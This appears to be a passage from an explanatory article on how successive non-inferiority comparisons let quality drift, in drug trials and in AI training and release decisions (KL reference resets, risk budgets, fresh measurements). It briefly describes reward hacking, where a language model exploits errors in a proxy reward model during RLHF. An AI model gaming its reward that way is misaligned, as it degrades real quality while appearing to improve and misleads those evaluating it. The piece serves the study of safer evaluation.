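A trial normally has a 2.5% chance of accepting a treatment that is worse by exactly the margin. If 10% of participants switch to the other treatment and the researchers analyse everyone in their assigned group, that chance can rise to 8–10%. In a simplified example, four independent trials each test a drug that is a full margin worse than the last. The chance that all four drugs pass is 1 in 2.6 million if each has a 2.5% chance of passing, and 1 in 10,000 if each has a 10% chance.

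A well-run trial is a strong defence against a chain of large steps down in quality but a weaker one against a chain of small steps. If a trial is large enough to have a 90% chance of passing a drug that equals its comparator, it will pass a drug that is worse by half the margin about 37% of the time. Four such drugs in a row, each compared with the last, would all pass about 2% of the time, leaving an accepted treatment two full margins worse than the original.

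Wide margins make this worse. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found that trials of coronary stents and heart valves often allowed relative margins above 1.5. If each of four successive generations were allowed a margin of 1.5, the last could have about five times the original rate of bad outcomes. The review also warns against accepting a loss of effectiveness in return for a benefit that exists only in theory. Designers expected absorbable stents to cause fewer late blood clots than conventional ones and to need a shorter course of medication, but expected benefits like these can fail to appear or be reversed.

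*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* concludes from registered and published trials that the margins don't prevent a loss of treatment effect on average. One possible reason it gives is that sponsors choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of huge trials. These margins permit decline, but they don't show that four generations of a particular drug actually declined. Biocreep requires a series of slightly worse drugs, and companies also develop better ones.

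### Resetting the reference during training

The same structure appears when developers train a language model in stages. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the developer makes this policy the new reference and trains again with the same reward, the factor applies a second time. After k stages, the result is

policy(a) ∝ reference(a) · exp(k · r(a)/β)

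which is also the solution for a single run with a penalty of β/k. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.3. Each stage can make an answer at most 28 times as likely as the stage before. After five stages the cap is about 17 million, the same as for one run with β = 0.06. A developer who reported only the divergence from the latest reference would miss nearly all of this.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that resets don't produce the same model as a weaker penalty, although the two are equivalent when every stage reaches its exact solution. They trained models to summarize online posts and used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human preferences. The table shows how often the gold model preferred each model's summary to a reference summary.

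| Model | Before training | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, none of the fixed-reference penalties tested matched the resets. A run with resets at β = 0.3 and one without them at β = 0.06 reached similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward. Gradually lowering β while keeping the original reference helped, but less than resetting it did.

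Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path training takes. Early in each stage, the proxy reward rises quickly and the model tends to sit on a sharp peak, where a small change in its parameters would greatly reduce the reward. Such peaks often come from errors in the reward model. With further training, the model settles in a flatter region, where the reward model is more accurate. The reset then keeps the next stage near that region, whereas a penalty for differing from the original model would pull it away.

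Resets don't always do better. On a second task, following general instructions, resets scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for three sizes of model, while an ordinary KL penalty scored 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. All these results measure average quality, so they don't show whether rare harmful answers became more common, and the cap of 17 million doesn't rule that out.

A moving reference is therefore not always harmful. It weakens the guarantee relative to the original, but if the systems improve, a later reference can be the better one to stay close to. A moving reference can even be stricter than a fixed one. If one release cuts the accident rate by 30% and the next is allowed to be up to 20% worse than that release, the next is still limited to 84% of the original rate, whereas a fixed reference with the same allowance would permit 120%. The danger comes from accepting a new reference only because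 it passed a comparison with the old one. In the summary experiment, the gold reward model was used to check separately that the new reference was better.

### Fixed references, risk budgets and fresh measurements

The simplest remedy is to compare every release with the same original system. If the allowance is 20%, the tenth release may be at most 20% riskier than the original. A developer could also compare each release with the safest one so far. That standard can never become looser, so this rule prevents drift and preserves past gains. However, the safest release may have looked unusually safe by luck, or may have been safe only because it could do very little.

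The equivalent in medicine is to tie the margin to comparisons with placebo. *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article about migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials. Suppose regulators required every successor to drug A to keep 8 points of A's 16-point advantage over placebo. If trials had shown only that drug B beat placebo by 8 points, regulators could not allow drug C to be any worse than B.

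A cumulative risk budget allows some increase in risk but limits the total. If ten releases together may at most double the risk, an equal share for each is a factor of about 1.07. With an original harm rate of 1%, detecting a 7% rise takes about 310,000 tasks per system, while detecting a doubling takes about 2,300. It therefore makes more sense to compare each release with the original and see how much of the budget is left. If several companies share a budget, they also have to agree on how to divide it, or each has a reason to use it up before the others do.

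The third option is to measure the absolute risk again at intervals. If each release may be up to 20% riskier than the last, and the risk is measured after every fourth release, it can roughly double between measurements. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are a step in this direction. Drug researchers can similarly add a placebo group to a non-inferiority trial, as the European Medicines Agency has suggested. *Through the looking glass* notes that this is often unethical when patients already have a treatment proven to save lives. For AI, the usual obstacle is that the harm is rare, so measuring again is most practical for harms common enough to count or for capabilities that a controlled trial can test.

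Critics of fixed references reply that someone deciding in 2026 whether to release a model can't bring back the tools of 2021, and that a beginner who doesn't get this model will probably use another one. They are right about the effect of a single release, but comparing a model with the current alternative can't show whether total risk has become too high, because the alternative's risk already includes the earlier increases.

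Developers can report both comparisons and replace an outdated reference without resetting the measured increase to zero. Suppose a budget allows beginners' success rate on a dangerous task to rise by six percentage points from a pre-AI level of 5%. If the rate with existing tools is 9% when the developer adopts a newer reference, the developer should carry forward the four points already used, leaving two. The developer can separately record any part of the rise that came from better textbooks or cheaper equipment, but a beginner's chance of success is still 9%.
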